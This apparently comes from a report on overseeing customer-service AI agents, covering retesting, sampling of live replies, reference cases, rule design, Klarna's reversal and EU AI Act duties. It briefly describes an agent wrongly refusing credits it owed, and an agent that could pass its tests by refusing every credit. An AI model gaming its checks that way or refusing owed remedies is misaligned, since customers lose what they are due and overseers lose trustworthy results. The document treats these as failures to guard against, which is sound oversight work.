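The evidence for releasing an agent applies to the version the company tested. Hsu and colleagues define a deployment by details including its model, software, tools, permissions and owner, and want each deployment to have a list of changes that cancel its approval. AWS's *Operational practices for agentic AI systems* describes performance slipping a little with each untested change to a prompt, tool or model. Nandi and colleagues found that a newer model can do worse than an older one on written procedures, so model upgrades need testing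 too.

The tests needed depend on what has changed. After changing the model, the company should run the whole reference set several times and return the agent to the approval stage for a week or two. After changing the billing tool, it can concentrate on complaints that involve the tool. When a policy changes, somebody must update the verdicts in the reference set before testing the agent. If the late-payment fee falls from $8 to $6 and the old cases still list $8 as correct, the agent will fail those cases when it uses the new fee.

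The company can't schedule a test for a change it doesn't know about, so it also has to keep reading live work. Suppose a handler reads 30 random replies a week and the agent begins making a new serious error in 2% of cases. The handler has a 55% chance of seeing no examples of the error in the first week. After four weeks, the chance of having seen none is still 9%, and about 32 customers have received a bad reply.

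The handler should therefore also read replies that are more likely to be wrong, such as those that led to a second complaint or a $40 credit. She must keep these separate when she estimates the error rate, or the agent will look worse than it is.

Every serious error she finds should become a case in the reference set, with the original records, the right outcome and the reason for it. The set should also include a similar case that calls for the opposite outcome. For example, if the agent wrongly gave a credit, the company also needs a case where a credit is due, because otherwise the agent could pass by refusing every credit.

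The company should number versions of the procedure and the reference set, as it does for the rubric, and record in each trace which versions applied. If a customer challenges a decision from March, staff can then look up the rule the agent had at the time. The head of complaints is the obvious owner because she already settles disputes about value judgements. AWS also says one named person should own the job description, and lists documents that nobody revisits as a common problem.

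### Three prohibitions or one better rule

After an incident, the quickest response is to forbid whatever the agent just did. Suppose the broadband company does this three times in two months:

| What happened | What the company added |
|---|---|
| The agent gave $20 to a customer who had lost service during announced maintenance | "NEVER give a credit for planned maintenance" |
| Two hours of announced maintenance lasted two days, and the agent refused a credit | "NEVER refuse a credit when maintenance overruns" |
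| A customer said maintenance had overrun when it hadn't, and the agent gave him $20 | "NEVER rely on a customer's account of an outage" |

Each line answers the last incident and helps to cause the next. The first two also contradict each other whenever planned maintenance overruns.

All three mistakes came from one missing fact, how long the outage lasted beyond the time the company had announced. The company can delete the prohibitions and correct the definition of a fault in step 2: "We are at fault for an outage if the network team confirms that it lasted 24 hours or more, not counting any maintenance time we had announced." The new definition gives the right result in all three cases, which the company can check by running them again.

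A prohibition is still useful while staff work out what went wrong, provided it has an expiry date. Some prohibitions should be permanent, such as the one on opening another customer's account, and software should enforce those.

Rules also become unnecessary over time. For example, once the company has a year of recorded reasons for goodwill credits, it no longer needs a rule that someone look them up by hand. To test whether another rule still matters, the company can run the reference set with and without it. If the results don't change, the owner should first check that the set contains a case the rule applies to, because a fraud rule will make no difference in a set with no fraud cases.

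### Klarna and other reversals

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a company that reconsidered its standard. In 2024 it announced that its AI assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched staff on customer satisfaction, cut repeat enquiries by 25% and resolved problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

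In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that he called cost "a too predominant evaluation factor" and said the result was lower quality.

The reversal was smaller than many headlines suggested. At that point, Klarna had hired two freelance agents under the new scheme, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that it was "very much still AI-first". Klarna had also never stopped using people. PYMNTS reported in *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* that it already outsourced work to a few thousand human agents, whom Siemiatkowski hoped the scheme would eventually replace. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna (2026) reported that its headcount had fallen 49% since 2022 and credited AI with making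 it more productive. According to Wilson (2026) in *Klarna’s AI Customer Service Roadmap*, Klarna now uses AI for routine requests and people for disputes, complaints and other sensitive cases.

It also isn't clear that Klarna measured only cost, since its 2024 figures included satisfaction and repeat enquiries. Good averages on easy questions may have hidden poor results on hard ones. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant and found that it recited documentation and quickly passed him to a person. But Siemiatkowski's reported remarks include no figures on quality, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell or for whom.

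The broadband company can check its own results for this. Its agent's 86% pass rate could combine 95% on 320 simple complaints with 50% on 80 disputes. If the company looked only at the average, it would release an agent that mishandles half of the disputes. Wilson similarly warns that the share of conversations an AI system completes without human staff can include customers who gave up.

Other withdrawals had simpler causes. SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* reports that Starbucks removed an AI stock-checking tool from all its stores after nine months because it confused oat milk with whole milk and sometimes missed products. Any sensible standard would have ruled out such errors, so the fault probably lay in the tool or in how Starbucks tested it.

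Rolling back an agent may be a sign of good monitoring. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reported that 74% of more than 2,500 industry leaders surveyed had shut down or rolled back an AI agent that communicated with customers. Among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature, the figure was 81%. Sinch, which commissioned the survey and sells communications software, thinks these companies notice failures sooner. That is plausible, but they may also run more agents, or have built their safeguards after something went wrong.

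Public examples of staged authority are easier to find than public release thresholds. Hsu and colleagues cite the payments company Stripe, which merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week after people have reviewed them. At the Singaporean bank DBS, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. These figures show that large companies keep people involved while agents do a lot of the work, but not how often reviewers reject that work.

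### What outside bodies require

Among laws and standards, the EU's AI Act comes closest to setting the bar for companies that use "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and monitor how the system works. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

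Most of these duties don't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws.

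A billing-complaints agent probably isn't high-risk. But if the broadband company served customers in the EU, a separate rule would require that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the Omnibus did not defer that rule.

Article 26 requires oversight but doesn't define what output the overseer should accept. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. It would look for a named reviewer with authority to decide, the event that makes the reviewer intervene, and a record of what happened. A company needs a standard for the work before it can specify when the reviewer should intervene.

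ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and outside auditors can certify compliance. Hsu and colleagues point out that a certificate does not cover how any particular agent behaves. They make a similar point about the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which gives guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks but sets no thresholds.

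NIST has since started work on agents specifically. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three priorities: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. None of these defines good work, though the law firm Pillsbury says NIST's work may cover methods for assessing agents' performance.

Even banks, which answer to some of the strictest regulators, have to fill this gap themselves. Under Article 26, they can meet the monitoring duty by following existing EU rules on their internal governance. Hsu and colleagues report that US federal regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk (SR 26-2) and referred banks to their general risk management.

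Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document to fill the gap. It would include gates and state how much autonomy a bank's agent has, where the agent may work, what it may do and which controls contain it. The bank could make these claims only on paper, test them itself, or pay an independent assessor to test them.

An assessor with a document like this could confirm that the broadband company's agent never exceeds its credit limit and always escalates after two failed lookups. She would still need the company's own rule to judge whether the right customers got the $20.
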